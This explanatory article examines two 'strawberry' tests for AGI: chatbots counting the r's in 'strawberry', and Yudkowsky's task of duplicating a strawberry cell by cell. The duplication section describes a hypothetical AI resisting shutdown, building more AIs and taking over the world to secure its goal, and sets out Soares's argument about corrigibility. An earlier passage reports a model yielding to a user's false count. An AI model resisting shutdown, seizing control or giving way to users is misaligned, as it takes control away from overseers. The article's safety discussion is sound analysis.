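# Defining artificial general intelligence by a single test: the strawberry tests and their problems

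## What artificial general intelligence means and why people look for one test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. It could reason, plan, write and learn an unfamiliar job, whereas most software does one thing. Several companies have made building AGI their goal, and some executives think it already exists. Whether they are right depends on what the term means, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. So people often use a threshold test, a single task that qualifies a system as AGI if it can complete it.

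Two such tasks involve a strawberry. In the letter-counting test, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, must say how many r's there are in "strawberry". The answer is three, and a schoolchild could give it. In the duplication test, an AI must put on a plate two strawberries that match cell for cell, though not molecule for molecule, a task nobody alive could do.

People use both tests informally, and no one seems to have proposed either as a full definition of AGI. Miessler (2025), in *The Worst AI Metric*, attacks letter counting as a test of AI intelligence, which is a looser idea than AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, came up with the duplication test mainly as a test of whether people could direct a very capable machine to do one hard thing and then stop. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a well-known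 set of AI puzzles, comes closest to defining AGI by a single disqualifying task. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, Kamradt says there is no AGI as long as people can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot, but doesn't single out any one problem.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each set off a runaway arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. The test was whether a machine could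 replace human brains in tasks ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle, whether or not it was conscious. Gubrud also thought that real systems would probably evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", and so doesn't seem to have expected a clear point at which AGI would arrive.

The phrase spread from a separate coinage around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love the name much but found the alternatives worse. The main rival was "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term. It implied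 that every other program was "weak", which seemed unfair to a chess machine like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only a few years later. He also objects to the word "general", because every system is better at some kinds of problem than others and so no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original aim while training computers to win at single games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a way of dismissing everybody else's work as trivial. Both accounts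 contrast AGI with *narrow* AI, which is competent at one kind of task, like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else.

Superintelligence, the other neighbouring term, means intelligence well beyond the human level. It is easily confused with AGI, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates the two by treating generality and level as different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet they were general, since a user could ask them for almost anything. In the older usage, AGI mostly refers to breadth. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence or something about consciousness. People who use the word that way will want a much harder test.

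### Definitions in use, and their gaps

The best-known definition today comes from the charter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by the company's chief executive, keeps AGI as the mission but does not define the term.

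Surveys of experts have often asked about "high-level machine intelligence" instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the definition that Müller and Bostrom used, on which a machine qualifies if it can do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". That sounds close to OpenAI's version, but the unit is the profession rather than the value of the work, and the bar is a typical worker. A third approach drops the labour market. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, and counts a system as an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who has to plan experiments and learn cause and effect from them. (Other researchers define AGI by scores across many tasks, or by levels.)

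All three are reasonable as descriptions of an ambition. The trouble starts when someone tries to use one of them to decide a case.

The range of tasks that count toward artificial general intelligence has changed. Early on, the term covered physical work, such as fixing a car. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that as robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages. Which work is valuable may also change, since work that a machine does for almost nothing may soon not be worth much.

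"Human level" also depends on which humans are used for comparison. Kamradt's foundation tested 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule. The average person scored 66 percent, but the pooled answers of five to ten people contained the right solution to every puzzle. A machine scoring 80 percent would be well above human level if the standard were the average person, but below it if the standard were the pooled answers.

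Tools and working conditions matter at least as much. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it ran through the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 percent on the same games when it ran through an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

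Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns gaps like these into blanks that anyone claiming AGI has to fill in. To say that a system $A$ is an AGI, one must name a family of tasks, a distribution $\mu$ that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ that limits computing power, memory, practice, time and outside tools. The system's generality is then its average performance on tasks $\tau$ drawn from $\mu$:

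$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

Majumdar also defines a stricter measure that accounts for reliability, the level of performance that the system reaches on all but a small share $\delta$ of tasks. Suppose a system does nine kinds of task perfectly and fails completely at a tenth kind. If all ten come up equally often, its average is 0.9, but if the tenth kind makes up half of the work, the average drops to 0.5. With equal frequencies and $\delta$ set at 5 percent, the system scores zero on the stricter measure, because it fails at one task in ten and the measure excludes only one in twenty. Someone could therefore report these results accurately and call the system either nearly human or useless.

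Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that leave the blanks empty are undefined rather than false. That is probably too strict for ordinary talk, since "fluent" is a useful word even though nobody has settled which sentences a fluent speaker must manage. But requiring people to fill in the blanks seems fair once they want a yes-or-no answer.

People do want a single test for AGI. In 2023, a research team at Microsoft announced "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that both sides of the argument that followed largely agreed on what the model could do, but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. Much the same happened with Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society notes that neither of them named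 a definition or a test. Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it lets him get more done but still lacks a creative spark.

### Why a single test appeals

A concrete task seems to avoid disagreements about how to define intelligence, because people with different definitions can still agree on whether a machine completed the task. In the "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, has some of the same appeal. The AGI Society lists more than half a dozen such proposals but concludes that no generally accepted test exists.

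Letter counting shows the appeal of a single test most clearly. Anyone can type the question and post the result, and strangers can check whether the answer is right by looking at the word. Serious testing is much more expensive. On an earlier version of the ARC puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 used about $30 of computing per task in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in a heavier one, according to Science News. Letter counting also attracts publicity. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* reported that when ChatGPT could finally count the r's, its official account on X announced this with the words "At long last". The duplication test is neither cheap nor something that anyone can try at home, but it replaces an abstract phrase about capability with a definite picture of two matching strawberries on a plate.

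A test that is easy to mark can still be hard to interpret. Researchers usually compare AI systems using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Letter counting is in effect a benchmark with one question. A benchmark's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the ability that people say it measures. A spelling test in tiny print has poor construct validity if half the class lost marks because of bad eyesight.

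The ARC puzzles are meant to measure how well a system picks up a new skill. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo suggests in Science News that they might only measure how well it recognises images, because earlier language models did well on similar puzzles when the grids were described in words. If so, a low score reflects poor image recognition as much as poor reasoning. Letter-counting tests may have a similar problem, because language models take in text as chunks rather than letters.

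Exams written for people are also hard to interpret when a machine takes them. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, so the exam is evidence of wider competence. Mitchell argues in Scientific American that this inference may not hold for a machine with the same score, because the machine may have repeated its training data. The score is therefore uncertain evidence of what the machine can do outside the exam, and AGI depends on those other abilities.

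### Three jobs a test can do

People who cite a test for AGI often don't say what they think passing or failing it would prove. There are three possibilities, which are easiest to see in an ordinary case, such as finding out whether a stranger speaks fluent Portuguese.

Knowing the Portuguese for "good morning" is a *necessary condition* for fluency in Portuguese. Every fluent speaker knows it, so anyone who doesn't is not fluent. Many tourists know it too, so knowing it proves very little. Holding an hour's unscripted conversation on whatever comes up is a *sufficient condition*, because only a fluent speaker could do it. It isn't necessary, because a fluent speaker might be too shy to try. Having a Brazilian passport is *evidence* of fluency. It makes fluency more likely without guaranteeing it, and how much more likely depends on how many passport holders don't speak the language.

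People disagree about how much success on a single test would show about AGI. Agüera y Arcas comes close to offering a sufficient condition when he calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to gain much broader abilities. Musser objects that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and other abilities. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage make a weaker claim. They drew up ten varied tasks and proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The ARC Prize Foundation is more cautious about its own games, and warns that even a full score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

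Under Kamradt's rule, by contrast, AGI arrives only when nobody can find a problem that people can solve and machines cannot. Every task within ordinary human reach is therefore a necessary condition, however trivial. A system that reliably miscounted the r's in "strawberry" would not qualify, whatever else it could do. Duplicating a strawberry would not be required, because no human can do it either.

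## Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Under a rule like Kamradt's, counting the r's in "strawberry" can decide whether a system is an AGI. In the summer of 2024, many of the leading chatbots got the count wrong, usually answering two instead of three.

### How the question spread

By late August 2024 the wrong answer was a running joke. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gathered some examples. One social media user kept a screenshot of the mistake to show to anyone who mentioned using AI. The author John Scalzi complained that you could get a chatbot to agree that there were three r's, then ask again in the same conversation and receive the wrong number. The magazine Inc printed an exchange in which the user spelled the word out for ChatGPT. The reply included a compliment on the user's clever trick, but the answer was still two. Press reports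 about an OpenAI project code-named Strawberry added to the joke, and Altman joined in by showing off the berries in his garden.

Some people took the mistake as proof that there was nothing behind the fluent text, and that AGI therefore had to be far off. One commenter on the Language Log post wrote that language models "are not AI" at all, and another that they have no mechanism for representing knowledge. But other commenters tried more words and got mixed results. A chatbot that failed on "strawberry" counted the r's in "raspberry" and "loganberry" correctly. A habit of answering "two" would explain the correct answer for "loganberry", but not for "raspberry", which has three r's. Someone else got GPT-3.5 to agree that "strawberry" has seven r's by raising the number one at a time, which is more a problem of giving in to users than of counting.

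What the mistake says about intelligence depends on what causes it.

### What a model receives instead of letters

The usual explanation is that language models take in text as *tokens*, chunks that are often parts of words, rather than as individual letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) describes tokens as a compromise. If models used whole words, they would have to choose each one from an enormous number of words, in every form and every language. If they used letters, they would have to make several times as many predictions to write the same sentence, and each prediction takes computing power. So developers build a vocabulary from letter sequences that occur often. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries.

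When somebody types the strawberry question into a chatbot, this happens:

1. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry".
2. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The number is arbitrary, like a product code.
3. The model looks up a long list of numbers for each code, the token's *embedding*. Training sets the values in the list.
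4. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which moves information from one token to another, and a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which works on each token separately.
5. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model outputs one with a high score, such as "2" or "3".

The letters disappear at step 2. There are no r's in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry", but the product code for "berry" doesn't show that it stands for five letters or that two of them are r's. To answer correctly, a model must have learned the spelling of each token from its training text, and must then add 0, 1 and 2.

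A tokenizer can also split the same word in different ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists ways of writing "strawberry" with capitals, a space in front or a bracket, and finds that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 tokens for the various forms of "apple". A model has to learn the spelling of each form separately.

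Rabe and colleagues also tested whether giving a model the spelling of each token helps. They trained two models of about 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the same data, but in one they mixed each token's embedding with information about its characters and their order. That model scored 27.4 percent on a letter-counting benchmark, compared with 12.6 percent for the other, and it counted three r's in "strawberry" instead of two. This suggests that hiding the letters makes counting less accurate, at least in very small models, although the model with the spelling built in still got nearly three in four questions wrong.

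### Whether tokens explain the mistakes

Tokenization does not seem to be the only reason models miscount letters. In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o got 82 percent right and the others between 27 and 61 percent. When Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to cut each word into single letters, accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

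One objection is that models rarely receive text as single letters, so the new input may have hindered them as much as it helped. Xu and Ma checked for this by spelling out film reviews character by character and asking models whether each review was positive. The models did only slightly worse than on normal text. This answers only part of the objection, because judging a review, unlike counting r's, doesn't require reading every letter.

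Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, got a different result when they asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, 10 to 20 letters long. When the letters ran together, so that each token contained several, the model was right 30 percent of the time if it answered immediately and 46 percent if it counted step by step in writing. When punctuation separated the letters, so that each had its own token, the figures were 51 and 97 percent.

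The two experiments may disagree because one used real words and the other used nonsense. A model can learn how to spell "berry" from its training text, so giving it the letters separately adds little. It can't have learned much about a random string of a's and b's, so separate letters give it information it has no other way to get. This explanation is a guess, but the larger studies of real words fit it fairly well.

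Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. Most models made a mistake in more than half of the words, and the best, GPT-4o, in 17 percent. The models seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word, which suggests they had learned a good deal of spelling, but they miscounted letters that occur more than once. For letters that occur exactly twice, the error rates were similar whether both fell in one token or in two. If the models' difficulty were in identifying the letters inside a token, one would expect a double r inside "berry" to cause more errors than two r's in separate tokens. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low, as when a model counts two r's in "strawberry".

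Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with seven models and strings of 4 to 10 letters drawn from a pool of 175,000. The models averaged 77 percent on counting a letter, and GPT-4o reached 89 percent. They also measured the correlation between each property of a word and a correct answer, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect negative relation, with accuracy falling as the property rises.

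| Property of the word | Average correlation with a correct count |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.05 |
| Letters per token | −0.14 |
| Length in letters | −0.21 |
| True number of the letter | −0.31 |

None of these is strong, but how the tokenizer splits a word matters less than how long the word is and how much there is to count. Tokens mattered more when models were asked where a letter is. The models averaged only 32 percent when asked for the position of a letter's last occurrence, and accuracy on position questions fell as the token containing the letter got longer. The standard explanation therefore works best for position questions, which hardly anyone was asking. Tokens explain why a model has to learn spelling, but they don't seem to explain most of its mistakes in counting letters in ordinary words.

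### What happens inside the network

If a model has mostly learned which letters are in a word, its counting must go wrong at some later step. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for that step in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 2 to 9 billion parameters, before and after the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They wrote 10,000 prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the right answer equally often 1, 2 or 3, and took the model's highest-scoring token as its answer.

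The raw models scored close to 33 percent, the score expected from guessing, and most of the instruction-trained models reached about 40. Their answers didn't look like attempts at counting. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" almost every time, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers. The balanced design exposes this. Most letters in an ordinary word occur only once, so a model that always answers "1" would score fairly well on an ordinary selection of words. That may partly explain why Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, scored 72 percent in Uzan and Pinter's test, which balanced its words by length.

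Datta and colleagues then trained *probes*. As a prompt passes through a network, every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. A probe is a small classifier that tries to recover some fact from that list. Theirs was about as simple as a classifier gets:

$$\mathbf{z}=W\mathbf{h}$$

Training sets the weights $W$, each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the score for one possible count, and the highest score is the probe's guess. On words that the probes had never met in training, they recovered the right count more than 80 percent of the time at most layers, when they read the hidden state at the word's last token. They could do so even when the model itself went on to give the wrong answer. In the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy dropped below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information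 seems to get lost on the way. (A probe shows only that the information is there. It doesn't show that the model makes any use of it.)

To see where the wrong answer takes over, Datta and colleagues used the *logit lens*, a technique that takes a hidden state from partway through the network and converts it into an answer as if it were the final one. At each stage they measured the gap between the probability of the answer that the model ended up giving and the probability of the correct one:

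$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed}) - P(\text{correct})$$

The gap at a given layer is the probability of the model's wrong answer minus the probability of the correct one. If the model gives "1" a probability of 60 percent and the correct "3" a probability of 25 percent, the gap is 35 percentage points. Across about 100 wrong answers, the gap widened mainly in the last layers. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the MLP in the second-last layer added about 4 percentage points, and the attention and the MLP in the last layer added about 9 and 8. In the Llama model of the same size, nearly all of the widening came from the last MLP. Datta and colleagues conclude that the late layers suppress a correct count in favour of a lazy default.

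The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is there. Datta and colleagues computed the gap only on questions that the models got wrong, so it had to come out positive in the end, and the last layers are where one would expect a model to settle on any answer, right or wrong. They do have a second line of evidence, from *activation patching*. In this method, researchers save the internal states from one prompt, copy them piece by piece into a run on an altered prompt (with "ada" in place of "apple", say), and see how far the preference for the original answer comes back:

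$$R=\frac{m_{\text{copied}}-m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{altered}}}$$

$m$ is the margin by which the original prompt's correct count outscores rival counts, measured on the original prompt, the altered prompt, and the altered prompt with the copied piece inserted. A result of 1 means the copied piece fully restores the preference for that count, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative number means it weakens the preference further. One attention component in the last layer of the Qwen model scored about −10 to −15 percent, which is consistent with the suppression explanation. No single component stood out as carrying the count forward, and small positive effects were scattered across many layers.

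These are small models from 2024, and they had to answer in a single step, without writing anything down first. Datta and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to much larger systems. They also argue that size doesn't help, since their models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than those of 2 to 3 billion, but that is a narrow range. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters got 81 percent in Uzan and Pinter's test, although the two sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

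*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested counting without spelling. The prompt lists the word "apple" ten times and asks how often it appears. Each "apple" is a single token, so the task doesn't require knowing the letters inside a token. Three of the five small models tested still failed, and each gave the same wrong number every time (8, 14 and 8). A probe could read the true count from the hidden states almost perfectly. Venkatesh traced the wrong number to an MLP between 85 and 93 percent of the way through each network, and switching it off changed the wrong answer.

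So the late MLP does help to cause the error, but it is less clear that the model had the correct answer before that point. In the smallest Llama model, the leading answer was 12 before that MLP and 8 after it, and both are wrong. A longer list of apples also makes a longer prompt, so the probe may have been detecting the prompt's length instead of anything like a count. Putting commas between the apples fixed the error in two of the three failing models, which suggests that their errors came from a response triggered by the format rather than from an inability to count. The two larger Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, counted ten apples correctly, so size did seem to matter in this task. But when Venkatesh replaced the fifth apple with a banana, both got the number of apples wrong.

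### Why writing the letters down works

A model that fails when it has to answer at once will often succeed if it first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y". Zhang and colleagues explain that counting one item at a time means updating a running total, with each update depending on the one before. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of these updates before it produces a token. Once it writes a token, the whole network runs again with that token as part of its input, so the text can hold the total. The model writes "s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3", and at each step it only looks at one letter and adds one if it is an r.

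Spelling the word out also gives each letter its own token, and counting in written steps depends on that. When strings of 20 to 30 letters ran together, GPT-4o mini was less accurate with written steps (9 percent) than without them (15 percent). When the letters were separated, written steps raised its accuracy from 16 percent to 82 percent.

For ordinary words this is enough. When Xu and Ma had GPT-4o reason before answering, its accuracy on their questions came close to 100 percent, and newer "reasoning" models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, do this without being prompted. Running code is more reliable still. One line of Python can count the r's because the computer stores the word as characters, not tokens. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming solved the counting tasks perfectly when prompted for Python code but failed when given only the question.

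Written reasoning doesn't remove every limit on counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan had more than a hundred versions of models count long rows of one repeated symbol. Each model counted correctly up to some length and then began to guess, often giving a round number such as 500 or 1,000. Versions with extra reasoning got little further. Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, made its first mistake at 27 items, well beyond the 10 letters of "strawberry".

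Whether a system passes the letter-counting test can therefore depend on what the tester lets it do or, in Majumdar's terms, on the budget. It seems harsh to forbid a model to write anything down, since people often use a finger or a pencil to count the letters in a long word. But it is fair to complain when a chatbot could have used such a method and instead gave a confident wrong answer.

### After the question became famous

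By 2025 any developer could foresee the embarrassment of a wrong answer to the strawberry question. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, and users quickly found ChatGPT insisting that "blueberry" has three b's, when it has two. One blogger then tested ten models on both words. Nine of the ten made no mistakes when asked 100 times about the r's in "strawberry". One of those nine, a version called GPT-5 Chat, was repeatedly wrong when asked 274 times about the b's in "blueberry".

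This is what one would expect if developers had put the strawberry question into their training data, but it doesn't prove that they did. Most of the other models were perfect on "blueberry" too, so they had learned more than one answer. Models could also have learned the strawberry answer without developers adding it deliberately. After 2024 many people explained online that "strawberry" has three r's, and the training data of any newer model would have included such explanations. Even the prompt that Fu and colleagues used gives the number of r's in "strawberry" as three, in an example of how to lay out the answer.

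*Training to the test* means improving a system's score on a known test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Xu and Ma did this deliberately with the model Llama 3, giving it extra training on questions about how often a letter occurs in a word. Its score on such questions doubled, from 35 to 70 percent. But its score for counting the *different* letters in a word fell from 58 to 35 percent, and its score for giving a word's length fell from 75 to 64 percent, which suggests that it had not become better at handling letters in general.

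On 28 April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users replied within hours with "cranberry", which also has three r's, and TechRadar reports that one of them got the answer "one". The announcement also claimed success on a trick question about a car wash, with similar results. TechRadar's own reporter, using GPT-5.5, got three for "strawberry" and two for "cranberry", and suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded a fix for particular words. The suspicion is reasonable, but a couple of tries can't confirm it. Even without hard-coding, a model that gets nine words in ten right will fail on some, and users looking for failures will find and post them.

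The episode is a small example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it to steer the economy. In early 2024 hardly anyone had a reason to prepare a model for a question about the r's in "strawberry", so a right answer was slight evidence that the model could also count the r's in "cranberry". Once the question was famous, the easiest way to stop the jokes was to fix that one word. A model with such a fix gets "strawberry" right whether or not it can count the letters in anything else, so its answer is no longer much evidence about other words.

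A test is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law if its questions change every time. Uzan and Pinter use a program to generate questions about any strings they choose, along with the correct answers. A developer could still train a model on thousands of such questions, but the model would have to learn something close to counting letters to do well on new ones. The strawberry question was easy to share because everybody asked about the same word, which also made it easy to prepare for.

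Chatbots kept getting letter questions wrong for a while after April. In June, Yank-Jacobs (2026) reported in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that ChatGPT had trouble counting the n's in the days of the week and that Google's AI summaries repeatedly said the word "Google" contained p's. The leading companies have since replaced those spring models.

The closest thing to a test of the autumn's models is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published on 24 November. The researchers started from easy questions that had gone viral because AI got them wrong, and wrote similar new ones so that no model could have seen the answers. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year had answered it wrongly. The 544 prompts come in groups of four, and each group tests the same skill in slightly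 different ways, so the exam is well suited to catching a model that has learned the answer for "strawberry" but can't do the same task for "cranberry".

The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a group only if a model succeeded consistently over repeated runs and all four variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the top score on that measure, 92.4 percent, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the other models, which included smaller and faster ones, were far less consistent.

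These overall scores cover many skills besides counting letters, so they don't show how often a current model would miscount "cranberry". But 73 percent of the wrong answers were to visual questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions about text and symbols. So typed spelling questions are probably among the easier ones for the newest models, at least when the models reason first. Several models did fail a published example involving letters, which shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

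## Duplicating a strawberry cell by cell

Yudkowsky meant the duplication test as a test of control, so anyone who turns it into a test of AGI has to discard most of it. It is older than the jokes about chatbots and has nothing to do with spelling.

People have confused the two strawberry problems. In 2024, when OpenAI's code name Strawberry became known, someone on the forum LessWrong asked, *Did they name it after the strawberry problem!?*, and one participant had to explain which problem they meant. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had picked a random word.

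### Where the task comes from

The earliest known source seems to be a conversation between Yudkowsky and the podcaster Sam Harris. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript in February 2018 as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. The instruction to the AI is "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level." Yudkowsky says he "sometimes" puts the point this way, so he had probably used the example before. A version that later circulated on forums also specifies a particular plate for the strawberries.

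Presumably each cell in one strawberry must match a cell of the same kind in the same position in the other, but the molecules inside the cells may differ. The instruction doesn't specify how close the match has to be.

Yudkowsky (2016) had already used strawberries in a simpler example in *Goal-concept identification*, when discussing how to convey to an AI a request like "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". He was concerned there only with conveying what a strawberry is, and deliberately left out the danger that the AI might mug somebody to get one.

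The 2018 version brings back such dangers and makes the task much harder. Yudkowsky wanted a task that was clearly physically possible and raised no deep moral question, but would force an AI to invent its own biotechnology. He thought getting an AI to do it "without destroying the whole damned universe" was at least 90 percent of the work of making advanced AI safe.

Suppose an AI cares only about the probability that the two strawberries end up on the plate. It can always raise that probability a little by preventing people from switching it off, building more AIs to help, or putting a fortress around the plate, and nothing in the instruction counts against doing so. A commenter on *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, a LessWrong post about a debate between Yudkowsky and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, adds that the project might take decades and that a nuclear war during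 that time would ruin it. If taking over the world gave better odds than leaving people in charge, it would be the best plan.

### Soares's three demands

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, described the task as placing the two strawberries on a plate and then doing nothing else. He saw three demands in it:

- Copying at the level of cells forces the AI to be *capable*.
- If the AI makes strawberries and not something else, its developers have shown that they can *direct* it.
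- If it then does nothing else, it is probably *corrigible*, which means that it accepts limits and lets people correct it or shut it down. (Soares allows that it might instead have a very good grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.)

Direction and corrigibility are part of *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to do what people intend. Soares expects AI to become capable regardless, and worries that it will do so without direction or corrigibility.

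He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. Then one system becomes so good at subjects like physics and bioengineering that it can work in situations far outside its training. Soares predicts that its skills will carry over but that its habit of accepting shutdown won't. Many kinds of training teach an AI to think accurately, because accurate thinking helps with almost any goal, but nothing comparable leads an AI to adopt the particular goal its developers had in mind.

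His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet once people were clever enough to understand this, they invented birth control. This is only one example, and developers, unlike natural selection, can look ahead and check their results. Soares grants that this gives developers a better chance, though he did not find the proposals of the time promising.

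Whether or not he is right, neither he nor Yudkowsky was defining AGI. They assumed that someone would build a very powerful system and asked whether anyone could control it.

### The capability demand as a threshold

Suppose the test keeps only the capability demand, so that a system counts as an AGI once it can make two matching strawberries. No person, university, company or government can do this, so as a necessary condition it would rule out humans too. The test demands far more than the human-level ability that most definitions of AGI refer to, and a system could lead the world in mathematics and still fail it.

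Duplicating a strawberry may not be a sufficient condition for general intelligence either. One participant in an online debate about Soares's ideas argued that narrow AI could do it. Human engineers would divide the problem into parts, and AI systems would design a component for each. Tiny robots would burrow into a strawberry and take readings. A statistical model would work out the strawberry's structure from the readings, and more robots would then assemble a copy from materials placed nearby, roughly as a 3D printer would. The participant thought that none of this would require an AI to plan more than a month ahead.

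This is a sketch of machines that don't exist, so it proves little about what narrow AI can do. But it points to a gap in the test, because two matching strawberries on a plate would not show how much of the general thinking the machine did and how much its engineers did.

Marking the test would also be difficult. An examiner would have to map the cells of both strawberries and compare them, which might be a research project in itself.

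### Unable, unequipped or unwilling

A system could fail to produce the strawberries for very different reasons. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what change would let it succeed.

| Cause of failure | What would fix it |
|---|---|
| The system can't work out a method | Better understanding |
| It has a workable approach but no laboratory, materials or time | Equipment and years of work |
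| It refuses, or pursues a different aim | A different motivation |

Failing to duplicate a strawberry counts against a system's intelligence only if the cause is a lack of understanding. A brilliant biologist would also fail without equipment, or if she thought the project was silly and didn't try.

In practice, a lack of understanding and a lack of means are hard to separate. The commenter on the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion guessed that the task would need at least a few decades of advances in materials science and nanotechnology, plus a lot of expensive equipment that nobody has built. (The question had mistakenly asked for a copy at the molecular level, which is harder.) The missing science is partly a lack of understanding, but acquiring it requires experiments, and experiments need equipment, which is a matter of means. An AI without a laboratory might therefore lack knowledge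 that it could acquire with one.

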